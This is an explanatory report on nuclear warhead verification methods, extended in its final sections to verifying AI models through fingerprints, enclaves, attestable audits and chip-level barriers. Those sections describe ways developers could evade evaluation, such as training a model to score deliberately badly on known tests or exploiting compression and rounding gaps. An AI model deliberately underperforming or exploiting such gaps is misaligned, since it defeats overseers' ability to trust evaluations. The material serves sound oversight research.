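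Repeating the test is slow, but checking a large batch at once has a similar effect. In *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) describe a host that wants to prove that 25 items are identical to a reference. The host prepares 26 negatives, which the inspector assigns at random to the 25 items and the reference. If one item is a fake, the host's one false negative must land on that item, so the host has a 96% chance of being caught. The chance is the same if all 25 are fakes, because the one honest negative must then land on the reference. With 13 fakes, the host's chance of escaping detection is about one in 10 million.

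These figures assume that the detectors always reveal a mismatch. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, allow for mistakes. With ten items including the reference, a cheat gets a lucky assignment at most one time in ten. If the detectors also miss one mismatch in ten, the cheat's chance of passing is at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. They suggest the risk of being caught might then be enough to deter a government from cheating. Three independent rounds would cut the chance of passing to less than 1%.

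### A trial with metal cubes

Philippe and colleagues built a small version at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel, arranged in a pattern under an aluminium hood, stood in for the warhead. A single row of seven bubble detectors sat behind them. The team exposed each object ten times, for about four minutes each time, and added the results, which gave an N of 1,191.

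They tested a matching pattern and four fakes. The P-value is the probability that a genuine item would differ from N by at least as much as the object did:

| Object under the hood | P-value |
|---|---|
| Same pattern as the reference | 0.47 |
| Pattern reversed from left to right | Below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | Below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | About 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 0.013 |

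The trial easily detected the three cruder fakes. The last result is less convincing because inspectors who rejected every item with a P-value of 0.013 or less would also reject about 13 of every 1,000 genuine warheads. Using more neutrons or repeating the test would reduce this problem.

The secrecy was good but not perfect. For the matching pattern, the average squared difference from N was 2,646, more than twice the ideal of 1,191. The extra scatter came from calibrating the detectors and from random errors in the image the team used to prepare the negatives. The errors in that image could leak information over many inspections, although a host could reduce them by measuring the reference for longer. The team also used only honest negatives, so the trial tested the measurement but not the inspector's random choice.

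A more basic weakness of fast neutrons is that they hardly distinguish between isotopes, although they show an object's shape and density well. Vavrek and colleagues argue that a fast-neutron image alone could not tell weapon materials from well-chosen substitutes. Glaser and Goldston (2015), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, propose adding a beam of slower neutrons. They simulated using this beam on a ball of plutonium 8 centimetres across to tell plutonium with 93.7% plutonium-239 from plutonium with 81.2%.

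### Hiding the measurement with a foil

A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed a method based on isotopes, which Kemp and colleagues set out in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016). It uses nuclear resonance fluorescence, in which an atomic nucleus absorbs gamma rays at specific energies and then emits gamma rays of its own. The energies it absorbs differ between isotopes.

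The operators send a beam with a broad range of energies through the warhead. Each isotope inside removes some of the rays at its own energies. The remaining rays hit a metal foil that contains the same isotopes in amounts known only to the host. The foil glows at those energies, and detectors shielded from the warhead record the glow. The glow dims with more of an isotope in the warhead and brightens with more of it in the foil, so a thick warhead with a thick foil could produce the same brightness as a thin warhead with a thin foil. The inspector can't tell which combination produced the glow, but can compare two objects measured with the same foil.

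Vavrek and colleagues tested this with plates of depleted uranium (mostly uranium-238) between layers of plastic, which stood in for high explosive. To make fakes, they replaced some or all of the uranium with lead sheets of almost the same mass per unit area, a swap that an X-ray would probably have missed. The fakes with no uranium differed from the genuine plates by 7.9 to 10.7 standard deviations, and one with half its uranium replaced differed by 4.6. When the team measured the genuine plates again on another day, the difference was 1.7, below their alarm level of 3.

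Each measurement took about an hour, but the plates were much thinner than a warhead. Vavrek and colleagues estimate that a purpose-built facility costing about $5 million could detect a lead fake in 15 to 20 minutes for one uranium design, and in about five hours for the hardest plutonium design they considered. Both estimates are for a single orientation. They did not test fakes with the right materials in the wrong shape. Inspectors would try to catch those by turning the warhead to random angles.

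The foil protects the design less well than preloaded detectors do, because the inspector sees the full spectrum. Vavrek and colleagues state that the method is not zero-knowledge. Each isotope produces several peaks, so an inspector might be able to write an equation for each peak and solve for the warhead and the foil together. The host could guard against this by adding plates of warhead material in secret amounts, so that the inspector could learn only an upper limit for the total. The team left these plates out of their experiment to get a stronger signal.

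Measuring a warhead from several orientations helps to catch fakes but also reveals more about it. Each measurement produces only one brightness value for each energy, but an inspector could try to combine many measurements into a picture. Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026), in *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, did this in a simulation, recovering the layers of simple spheres with up to three shells from 1,030 readings with 1% noise. They assumed a perfectly round object with a known centre and left out the foil, so they did not break the full scheme. But their work suggests that the two sides need to limit the number of measurements. Vavrek and colleagues suggest using a different foil for each orientation.

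### Slower neutrons

The MIT group has also used neutrons that are much slower than those in the Princeton trial. At these speeds, each isotope strongly absorbs neutrons of particular energies. Slower neutrons take longer to reach the detector, so their energies can be worked out from their arrival times. *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* (Hecla and Danagoulian, 2018) reported from simulations that such a system would detect fakes without revealing a warhead's isotopes or shape. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) then found experimentally that the method responds to both isotopes and geometry. A filter hides the design by physically altering the beam. If the filter exactly complements the warhead, a real warhead can produce an almost blank image and a fake can produce one that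 shows details, according to I-Connect007's *For Nuclear Weapons Reduction, a Way to Verify Without Revealing*.

These experiments still recorded a full spectrum of arrival times, and it is hard to prove that a record this detailed contains no secrets. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, built a circuit that discards nearly all of it. The circuit counts only the neutrons that arrive in two agreed periods, each lasting a few millionths of a second. Uranium-235 absorbs neutrons strongly in one period. Neither uranium-235 nor uranium-238 does in the other, so the second count guards against a fake made of a material that absorbs neutrons of every energy. The inspector sees the two counts and compares their ratio with that of the reference.

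Kowitt and colleagues used weapons-usable uranium, a foil enriched to 91.7%, to stand in for the genuine warhead part. A plate of depleted uranium stood in for the fake, and a uranium sheet of intermediate enrichment served as the secret mask. The ratio was 0.372 for the genuine part and 0.482 for the fake, a difference of six standard deviations. Two measurements of the genuine part on different days agreed closely. The comparison was easy, though, because the two samples were near opposite extremes of enrichment. The team used only data from days when their neutron source was steady, and they have not yet tried plutonium or a fake with the wrong shape.

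Other researchers are trying to avoid preloaded detectors. In *Real-Time Zero-Knowledge-Protocol Radiography for Warhead Verification*, Goldston, Gläser and colleagues propose printing the negative on a transparency and using a mirror to combine it with the live image, so that a camera captures only the sum.

### How much an inspector learns

These designs each leak information in a different way, which makes them hard to compare. In *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols*, Macdonald and Kemp (2018) propose comparing them by how much closer each one moves the inspector's beliefs to the truth.

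In the simplest case, the measure is the base-2 logarithm of a ratio, the probability that the inspector gives to the true answer after the measurement divided by the probability they gave it before. Suppose an inspector thinks that a core could have any of eight masses, all equally likely, and after the measurement gives the true mass a probability of one half. The probability has doubled twice, from 1/8 to 1/2, so the inspector has learned two bits. If the measurement had lowered the probability they gave to the true mass, the figure would be negative. The usual measure of information, the fall in the inspector's uncertainty, would count growing confidence in a wrong answer as learning.

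Averaged over many warheads and readings, the learning splits into two parts:

- **Natural learning** depends on how closely the readings follow the secret property. The host can calculate it without knowing what the inspector believes.
- **Corrective learning** depends on how far the readings differ from what the inspector expected. The host can only estimate it, by guessing what the inspector already thinks.

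Corrective learning is never negative on average, so the host can treat natural learning as a minimum for the total leak, provided the inspector understands how the measurement works. The leak has no general maximum. In the ideal version of the Princeton protocol, natural and corrective learning are both zero, because every genuine warhead produces the same distribution of totals and the inspector expects exactly that distribution.

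The minimum is least useful for some of the most important secrets. Warheads of one type vary slightly, and natural learning covers the property that varies, such as the mass of each core. But the design fixes the average mass, and Macdonald and Kemp's formula gives zero natural learning for a fixed number, however much the inspector finds out about it. All of that learning is corrective, so the host must again guess what its rival already knows.

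### When a test fails

The proof that the totals reveal nothing applies only when the item matches the negative. If it doesn't, the totals reveal part of the negative. This may deter cheating, since a host that presents a fake risks exposing the design of its real warheads. But an honest host can fail a test by accident and run the same risk.

A panel at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, examined this problem in Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues' *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. If a container is slightly misaligned, each edge inside the warhead shows up as a strip of high counts next to a strip of low ones. A misalignment too small to notice in one test could produce a visible pattern over many. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the inspector would see the whole negative. Inspectors would also want proof that the equipment can reject a fake, but demonstrating this with real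 negatives would reveal part of the secret.

The panel's main remedy is to shuffle the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles. The inspector could still see that some totals were wrong, but not where in the image they came from. The panel was unsure whether the spread of the totals might still reveal something.

Another option is to let the host see the results first. Glaser and Goldston suggest that the inspector could photograph the detectors without developing the film. The host would check the detectors in private and release them if they showed nothing sensitive. The inspector would then compare them with the photographs to make sure nobody had altered them. This protects an honest host, but Marleau and colleagues warn that the inspector's random choice is less useful if the host can withhold results. A host with a fake warhead could blame every failure on a misaligned container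 and ask for another try.

### The first genuine warhead

A perfect comparison proves only that the items are the same. Marleau and colleagues point out that all the items a host has declared could match each other and also match an empty container. They saw no way to do without a reference warhead that the inspector already trusts.

The usual proposal is to take the trusted warhead from a weapon in service. Inspectors would arrive unannounced at a randomly chosen launch site and pick a warhead from one of its missiles. To have a good chance of deceiving them, the host would have had to put fakes on many of its missiles, weakening its own deterrent. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on the host's incentives and does not measure whether the warhead is real. Vavrek and colleagues call the problem open, because a full answer would require secret knowledge of how a country moves and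 stores its warheads. The method also needs a trusted warhead of each type, and inspectors cannot get one this way if the type is no longer on any missile.

In the Princeton protocol, the reference warhead has to be available at every later inspection, and the inspector has to be sure each time that nobody has swapped it. Storing a disguised measurement of the reference removes both requirements, but the two sides then have to guard the measurement and the foil that disguised it.

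AI models are much easier to compare than warheads. A model is a file, so inspectors can check that two copies are identical by comparing their digital fingerprints, with no random noise and without seeing the weights. But they still need a reference, because matching fingerprints could show that a company uses the model it submitted for testing only if the inspectors know which model is really in use. Fingerprinting a model while it is serving customers, at a time the inspectors choose, would be the equivalent of taking a warhead from a missile. At a company without a product, such as SSI, inspectors would have to fingerprint a model while it is doing internal work.

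## How both sides come to trust the equipment and the item measured

An inspector who suspects that the host rigged a sealed machine has little reason to trust its green light. Alexander Glaser, one of the designers of the marble protocol, said in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that if you own the weapon, build the machine and control the room, "you can design a machine that always gives you a green light". If the inspector builds the machine instead, the host has to worry that it secretly stores or transmits the readings.

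Each side therefore checks the same machine for a different fault. The host makes sure that it leaks no secrets (certification), and the inspector makes sure that its results are accurate (authentication). *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) lists ways of doing both. The host looks for radio signals, signals on the cables and sounds that could carry information out. It also looks for indirect leaks. For example, if a machine stops once it has counted enough gamma rays, a short run indicates a strong source. The inspector compares the parts with a trusted copy under X-rays or a microscope, reads the software, and tries the machine on known samples.

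Testing the equipment on known samples is not enough to establish trust in it. Such tests will not reveal a hidden switch that lets the host make the equipment work correctly during testing and give a false result in actual use.

The order of the checks also matters, because whoever handles the machine last could have altered it. Tolk says only trusted people should be alone with a machine once the host has certified it. But then the inspector can't be sure it is still the machine they authenticated. The inspector also can't take it apart after it has measured a warhead, because it might still contain traces of the measurement. So the inspector has to finish authenticating the machine beforehand and rely on seals to show that nobody has opened it since.

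Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, concluded that thirty years of research had not produced a machine that met both demands.

### Taking copies apart

A thorough examination can destroy a machine. The usual remedy is to build several identical copies and let the inspector pick some at random. The inspector takes these to a trusted laboratory, dismantles them there and never returns them. The remaining copies are available for inspections.

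Suppose that the host supplies ten copies and has rigged one of them. The inspector examines five. The rigged copy is as likely to be among those five as among the five left over, so the inspector has a one-in-two chance of finding it. The same answer comes from counting the selections that miss it:

$$P(\text{miss})=\frac{\binom{9}{5}}{\binom{10}{5}}=\frac{126}{252}=\frac{1}{2}$$

A coin toss may seem a poor safeguard, but the host also needs the rigged copy to be the one that measures the warhead. If the inspector picks that machine at random from the remaining five, the host succeeds only one time in ten. Rigging more copies doesn't help:

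| Copies rigged, out of ten | Chance that the inspector finds one | Chance that a rigged copy escapes and measures the warhead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 78% | 9% |
| 3 | 92% | 5% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.4% |

Examining nine copies instead of five would raise the chance of catching a single rigged copy from 50% to 90%. It would not change the 10% chance that the rigged copy ends up in use, which depends only on how many copies there are. These figures also assume that the laboratory always recognises a rigged copy. If it did so only half the time, the chance of catching the rigged copy by examining five would fall from 50% to 25%.

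The host can protect itself in the same way by taking apart copies of any machine the inspector supplies. Tolk also recommends buying parts anonymously, so that nobody can tamper with them on the way, and buying enough chips from a single production batch to last the whole agreement.

### A barrier built by two countries

Another remedy is for the two sides to design the machine together. Britain and Norway began doing this in 2007, in what Cliff and colleagues call the first such joint work between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. Britain could not tell the Norwegians anything that might help someone make a bomb. According to a UK government account of the project, the team therefore built its first machine to detect cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that stood in for weapon material, so that everyone could discuss the design freely.

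The second machine checked whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold, and it reported only pass or fail. It ran on batteries and was made of standard electronic components around a simple processor. In late 2012 the team tested it at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, on plutonium samples of hundreds of grams with a range of ratios. They then changed the analysis to make it more accurate and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples, according to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015).

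The team also wrote the software twice, once in the programming language Ada and once in assembly code, to see which version would be easier to authenticate. Ada is fairly easy for people to read, but a program called a compiler has to translate it into instructions for the chip, so an inspector also has to trust the compiler. Assembly code is tedious to read but very close to the instructions the chip runs.

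Norway and the United Kingdom stress that the machine is a research tool and would be hard to use in a real inspection. Joint design lets both sides understand how the machine should work, but each must still check that the copy in front of them matches the design and that nobody has altered it since. The two governments describe both checks as elaborate and time-consuming.

### A computer from the 1970s

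Many earlier information barriers were too complicated to check thoroughly. One American design from the 2000s used Windows XP to collect its data. Kütt and Glaser instead built a barrier around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern chip. Hobbyists have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a large working replica.

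Two arguments support using such an old chip. It has so little computing power that hiding a switch in it would be extremely difficult. It is also implausible that someone in the 1970s planted a flaw to defeat a kind of machine that nobody had yet designed, and that the flaw has gone unnoticed since. AI evaluators cannot use such old chips, because large models need modern ones.

The Princeton machine is a template system. It sorts gamma rays by energy into 256 channels, combines these into 12 groups, and compares the count in each group with the count from a trusted reference item:

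$$\chi^2=\sum_{i=1}^{12}\frac{(M_i-T_i)^2}{T_i}$$

Here M is the number of gamma rays from the item in each group, and T is the number from the reference. If the reference gave 1,000 counts in one group and the item gave 1,100, that group would add 10 to the total. The item fails if the total is above an agreed limit.

Kütt and Glaser used cobalt-60 as the reference and made a fake by adding a weak caesium-137 source. They measured each 150 times, and the totals for the two did not overlap. Each measurement took two to three minutes, and the spectra were about as good as those from a modern instrument. This is good evidence that a very simple computer can make the measurements, but weaker evidence that it can detect cheating, because they used small laboratory sources and no nuclear material, and the fake gave off gamma rays at an energy where the reference had no peak.

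The prototype also has the indirect leak that Tolk warned about. It stops after 262,144 counts, so an inspector could time the measurement and estimate how strongly the item radiates. The host could fix this by having the light come on after a set time. It is harder to show that an old chip is in fact old. Kütt and Glaser suggest comparing the chip with the known circuit under a high-resolution X-ray microscope, or finding a way to confirm its age. The two circuit boards that connect the detector to the computer are new, so the argument from age does not cover them.

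A template system must also store the secret reference measurement. Glaser has since proposed keeping it on punched cards. Masks would let the inspector see agreed features, such as the total count in one energy group, and cover the rest.

### Following the warhead

Even a perfect machine tests an item only at one moment. A warhead on its way to dismantlement passes through stores, vehicles and workshops, and the host could swap it at any point. The chain of custody is meant to prevent this. Inspectors put a tag on each container to identify it and a seal to show whether anyone has opened it. One electronic seal that the IAEA uses sends light around a loop of optical fibre and records when the loop is opened and for how long. Cameras cover the rooms, and often one another. Portal monitors at the exits check people and equipment for radioactive material.

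Seals protect the measuring equipment in the same way. But an inspector needs to know something about the object a seal is attached to in order to judge whether the seal will work. In a British-Norwegian exercise in 2010, the host would not discuss how its warhead containers were made, so the inspectors couldn't judge whether someone could bypass the seals.

The hardest part to follow is the dismantlement itself, which inspectors can't watch. For verification research, the United States and Britain define it as separating a warhead's nuclear material from its high explosive. The warhead enters the room in one container, and its parts leave in at least two. Inspectors can fairly easily confirm that the container meant for plutonium holds some. Confirming that it holds all of the warhead's plutonium is much harder, and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2017) says the technology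 to measure this directly is not fully developed. Inspectors can instead look for plutonium everywhere else, including in the explosives container, in the empty room and on everyone who leaves.

### The exercise at Burghfield

*Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes an exercise in which the United States and Britain tried this out from July 2010 to December 2011. Britain played Avalonia, a fictional nuclear-armed country that was to dismantle a warhead, and the United States played Tachonia, another fictional nuclear-armed country that was to verify the dismantlement. The teams spent 18 months negotiating an agreement, choosing equipment and writing procedures. In November 2011 the American team went to Burghfield, a working British nuclear weapons plant, to monitor the dismantling of a realistic mock-up with real nuclear material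 and simulated explosives.

The teams built a "room within a room" around the work area, with cameras, radiation portals, seals, and panels that would show tampering. The inspectors could control everything that crossed this boundary, so they did not need to search the whole plant for missing plutonium.

The exercise brought out the conflict between certification and authentication, which became personal. The Americans thought that authenticating equipment was their own business and did not expect to explain why they accepted or rejected a device. The British expected an equal say, partly because a mistake could lead the inspectors to declare, wrongly, that they could not verify the dismantlement. According to Hauck and Russell, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, the inspectors found the host's questions "intrusive and controlling",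 and when they dismissed them, the host began to doubt that the inspectors sincerely wanted to cooperate.

Both sides had reasonable concerns. A host that asks exactly what the inspectors are looking for may be honest and have good reason to worry about botched checks, but a dishonest host would want to know too. The teams might have avoided the quarrel by agreeing beforehand who had to explain what to whom.

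NNSA concludes from this and earlier exercises that monitoring warheads and their dismantlement is technically feasible. But this exercise was easier than a real inspection because the two countries are close allies with a treaty that lets them share nuclear weapons secrets, so a leak would have done little harm. In a 2008 exercise, they did without a working information barrier and had an American physicist do its job by hand, an arrangement rivals could not use.

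### An inspection that failed

The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which by 2024 had 30 member countries and the European Union, has tested similar procedures with a wider group. Its NuDiVe exercise at Jülich, Germany, in April 2022 involved experts from 11 countries, who played either inspectors or hosts from a fictional nuclear state. A radioactive source imitated about 50 grams of plutonium. Only the hosts could handle equipment, while the inspectors gave them instructions and watched. The inspectors had seals, five cameras, a portal monitor and a camera that could show gamma rays coming from hidden spaces. They also had a template machine, which in this exercise checked that the warhead arriving at the facility was the one measured earlier.

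The trouble began after the dismantlement, according to the organisers' NuDiVe documentation. The procedures required the hosts to seal the plutonium container first, before anything left the room, but both teams agreed to start with the other containers. The hosts then suggested sealing the plutonium container in an equipment room, because they mistakenly thought they needed a terminal there. The inspectors on the spot agreed without asking their leader, so the container went unsealed to a room that nobody had searched, where a single inspector stood among several hosts. One of the two cameras in that room froze for a few minutes. Then the terminal for the electronic seal broke down, and the hosts' technicians brought in a spare that nobody had declared authenticated.

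When the inspectors reviewed the video, they could not rule out that a host leaning over the container had added or removed something. They also did not want to rely entirely on their colleagues' word, since an inspector might have been distracted, threatened or bribed, so they reported that they could not confirm the dismantlement. The hosts accepted part of the blame for the misunderstanding but were confident that no plutonium could have gone missing.

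The inspectors' refusal was reasonable, since a chain of custody exists so that nobody has to take the host's word. But the result was a failure of completeness, because a host that had apparently done nothing wrong did not pass. The inspectors also broke the rules by asking the hosts to copy files onto a storage device the inspectors had brought, which the hosts plugged into the secure terminal.

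Some of these problems came from the exercise itself. The pandemic had prevented the teams from meeting in advance, many participants had not learned the procedures, and several were new to the subject. The independent evaluators recommended never leaving an inspector alone and following the agreed steps strictly. They thought the video system was crucial and that better coverage might have saved the inspection. The teams worked together fairly well but did not verify the dismantlement. NTI's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise* is nevertheless more positive, concluding that NuDiVe showed that countries with and without nuclear weapons can work together on credible verification.

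Some other exercises have involved only discussion. At one in April 2025, experts simulated the disarmament of three fictional nuclear states under a regional treaty, as Yanikömer describes in *Irreversibility and Compliance in Regional Nuclear Disarmament*. The partnership has concluded that no inspection can give complete confidence, and that confidence must build through many checks over a long period. It also wants to pay more attention to methods that need no radiation measurements or information barriers, according to the European Leadership Network's *10 at 10* (2024).

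### A passport for each warhead

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes one such method, a "Warhead Passport", which is a secret record of everything that happens to a warhead. The host keeps the record in a form that it can't change without being detected. The proposal is aimed particularly at short-range nuclear weapons, which past treaties have largely left unchecked.

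Whenever the host moves, repairs or dismantles a warhead, it records an entry giving the time, the place, the warhead's status, the operation, the people responsible and the identity of certain parts. It sends the other country only a commitment, which is a digital fingerprint of the entry. Before making the fingerprint, the host mixes secret random data into each field. Otherwise the other country could fingerprint every base on a list and see which one matched.

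Each entry also contains the fingerprint of the warhead's previous entry, so altering an old entry would break the link to the next one. With each commitment, the host sends a zero-knowledge proof that the new entry follows the treaty's rules, for example that a journey took a permitted length of time or that the warhead was dismantled at an approved plant.

The commitments all look alike, so the other country can't tell which warhead each one concerns, or even how many warheads there are. At agreed intervals, it may challenge some of the commitments. Suppose the United States takes a warhead to its Pantex plant in Texas for maintenance. Russia later picks the commitment for that entry and asks for the place and the operation. The United States reveals those two fields and proves that they were in the original entry. If it also reveals the link to the previous entry, Russia learns that both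 entries concern the same warhead.

The rules allow for accidents. If a blizzard makes a train journey take too long, the host can't produce the normal proof. The host then marks the entry as an exception and gives the reason. The other country either accepts this or asks a joint commission to look into it.

Each country may distrust the other's mathematics, so each entry gets two fingerprints, one made by an American standard method and one by a Russian one. The host would have to defeat both methods to forge an entry, so the inspector needs only one of them to be sound. But either method could leak information about the entry on its own, so the host needs both to keep its secrets.

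The system appears practical. In tests, a proof took about 37 minutes to prepare and a fraction of a second to check. Handling 10,000 entries a day would take about 260 computers like those used in the tests, a trivial expense for a nuclear power.

A passport makes lies harder to sustain because the host has to commit to its account before it knows which entries the other country will challenge. If a satellite shows a convoy leaving a base, the other country can later look for a matching entry, and the host can't add one after the fact. A passport could also cover decades, whereas seals and cameras cover a warhead only while inspectors have access to the site.

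But the proofs show only that the records follow the rules, not that they match the actual warheads. If the host registers a dummy as a warhead, it can move, store and dismantle the dummy with valid proofs at every step. If a country has 1,000 warheads and registers 900, there are no entries to challenge for the other 100. Participants in the British-Norwegian project called the difficulty with dummies the initialisation problem. Template measurements face the same problem, because the first warhead measured must be known to be genuine. Mona Dreicer, in Göttsche and Glaser's collection *Toward Nuclear Disarmament*, suggests that a country could start with a narrow declaration and add detail later. For total disarmament, she argues, the declarations would ultimately have to include the history of all past weapons work, so that others could check whether they were correct and complete.

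Perry and Zhukov answer that both countries already keep accurate databases of their warheads, because losing track of a warhead would be dangerous and foreign intelligence might expose a second, false database. This is a fair argument that a host would be unlikely to invent movements for hundreds of warheads. It is less convincing for a few warheads that the host leaves out and never moves. Perry and Zhukov expect the system to work alongside inspections.

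An AI developer could keep a similar chain of commitments for each model, from the start of training through every later change. This would give inspectors a history of the model that the developer could not change without detection, but the chain would not reveal a model that the developer had never registered.

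## Testing an AI model in sealed hardware or by cryptographic proof

The closest AI counterpart of an information barrier is a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a sealed area of a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter what is inside. The developer loads the model's weights and the evaluator loads a test. The enclave then runs the test and releases only the agreed score.

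The chip produces an attestation instead of a green light. This is a signed statement of exactly which program it ran and on what data. When an enclave starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software inside and signs it with a secret key that nobody should be able to extract. The evaluator, who can be on another continent, checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of software they have already examined.

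An AI barrier also has to protect the evaluator's secrets. Warhead inspectors can usually tell the host what they will measure, but an AI evaluator has good reason to hide its questions, because a developer that knew them could train its model to do well, or deliberately badly, on them.

### An audit in an enclave

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a full procedure for this and built a prototype. They assume that the developer won't share its weights, that the auditor will share the test only with a regulator, and that the whole thing runs on someone else's computers. They set six goals:

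- **Model verifiability:** the attestation identifies the exact weights and code that the auditor tested.
- **Audit verifiability:** it also identifies the approved version of the test.
- **Confidentiality:** the weights stay hidden from the auditor and the test stays hidden from the developer.
- **Transparency:** the fingerprints are public, and anyone can rebuild the enclave's software to check it.
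- **Statelessness:** nothing from one session remains for the next.
- **Output verifiability:** a user can check that a reply came from the audited model.

The procedure works as follows.

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test.
2. If the model is too large for the enclave that will run the test, the developer first puts it through another enclave. This one makes a compressed copy, which stores each weight less precisely, and attests that the copy came from the original.
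3. A fresh enclave starts and creates an encryption key. The developer and the auditor check its attestation, then encrypt their files so that only this enclave can open them.
4. The enclave runs the test and produces one overall result.
5. It signs a statement linking that result to the fingerprints of the model and the test. The statement goes into a public log, and the enclave shuts down.
6. Later, when a user sends a prompt, another enclave loads the model and compares its fingerprint with the one in the log. If they differ, it stops. If they match, the user gets a reply with a signed statement linking it to the model and its score.

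Schnabl and colleagues built the prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which run on ordinary processors, not GPUs, the specialised chips that normally run AI models. This restricted them to a small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries of articles) and ToxicChat (messages that may provoke toxic replies). The table compares the enclave with an ordinary processor and with a GPU running the uncompressed model. A token is a chunk of text about four characters long.

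| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Multiple-choice questions correct | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to the reference | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it doubled the price because the team had to rent a larger machine. Most of the expense came from running the model without a GPU. The 21.7-fold overhead that Schnabl and colleagues report compares the ordinary processor, without the enclave, to the GPU. By their prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, and 100,000 tokens took 15 hours instead of eight minutes.

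They expected enclaves on GPUs to bring the overhead down to perhaps five times. By November 2026, according to Miller's *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026), several smaller companies were selling access to models that run in such enclaves, and OpenAI had said it was testing the idea. These services use enclaves to protect customers' prompts, but an audit needs much the same hardware.

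The compression is a bigger concern than the price. The compressed model answered 7.5 percentage points fewer questions correctly than the full one on the GPU, partly because it had less room for text. In a separate comparison, going from 8 bits per weight to 4 lowered the score by only about one point. But any loss matters in a test for dangerous abilities, because a compressed model could score below a threshold that the full model would exceed. The developer could then use an accurate attestation of the compressed model's result to deploy a full model that would have failed the test.

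### From the tested model to the one in use

The fingerprints in an attestation can also show whether the developer is using the model that the evaluator tested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that an enclave take the model's fingerprint at the test and again in deployment, and that inspectors re-run part of the training to confirm that it produced the same weights. Without enclaves, evaluators could ask the deployed model some of the same questions and see whether it performs about as well as before. This would be easier to arrange, but a developer could also cheat more easily.

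The drawback of fingerprints is that any change to the model, however small, produces a mismatch. If a developer retrains its model slightly to make it more polite, the old score no longer applies, and the evaluator has to repeat the test or verify the change.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTune, a system for verifying fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, usually on a small set of examples. AFTune is for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model whose weights they may not see. Large models don't fit in an enclave, so AFTune runs the training on ordinary chips and uses enclaves only to check parts of it afterwards.

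A model consists of layers, which process the text one after another, and training adjusts the weights in many small steps. AFTune divides this work into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps. The company stores the numbers that pass into and out of each block and sends the customer their fingerprints. After training, the customer picks some blocks at random. An enclave loads each one, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the stored numbers. Because each block has to start where its neighbour ended, a series of local checks can cover the whole run.

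Suppose a model has 32 layers and the company trains it for 300 steps. If each block covers four layers and three steps, the run has 8 × 100 = 800 blocks. If the company secretly swaps in different weights partway through, the eight blocks covering that point in the run will fail if checked. A customer who checks 80 blocks at random has a 57% chance of picking at least one of the eight, and one who checks 240 has a 94% chance. If the company tampers with only one block, the chances fall to 10% and 30%.

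AFTune has two gaps that matter for safety. First, chips round numbers slightly differently, so the enclave has to accept small discrepancies, and a cheater might hide something in them. Second, AFTune's customer supplies the training data and so knows what is in it, but an evaluator checking a secretive developer would not. The enclave could confirm that the developer trained on the fingerprinted data, but it would not detect whether that data taught the model to break into computers.

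### Barriers built into the chips

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose putting a barrier around every advanced AI chip. Each device, called a flexHEG, would hold the chip and a second, simpler processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. The second processor would see everything that went in and out. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would wipe its secrets, including the key it uses to sign statements, and could also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses. The design would be public so that rival states could examine it.

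In an evaluation on these devices, the evaluator would not see the weights or the model's structure, the developer would not see the questions, and both would get the result. Other researchers had already built a prototype of such an evaluation with existing enclaves. FlexHEGs would add a link to training, because the second processor could run the test at regular intervals while the developer trained a model and block further training once the score crossed an agreed threshold. That would suit a treaty rule like Baker's limit on hacking skills.

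FlexHEGs are still a proposal, and an ambitious one. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect it to take years, and they think early versions may have to compromise on security. They also expect that someone would still have to inspect the devices in person from time to time, which requires a register of who owns them and where they are.

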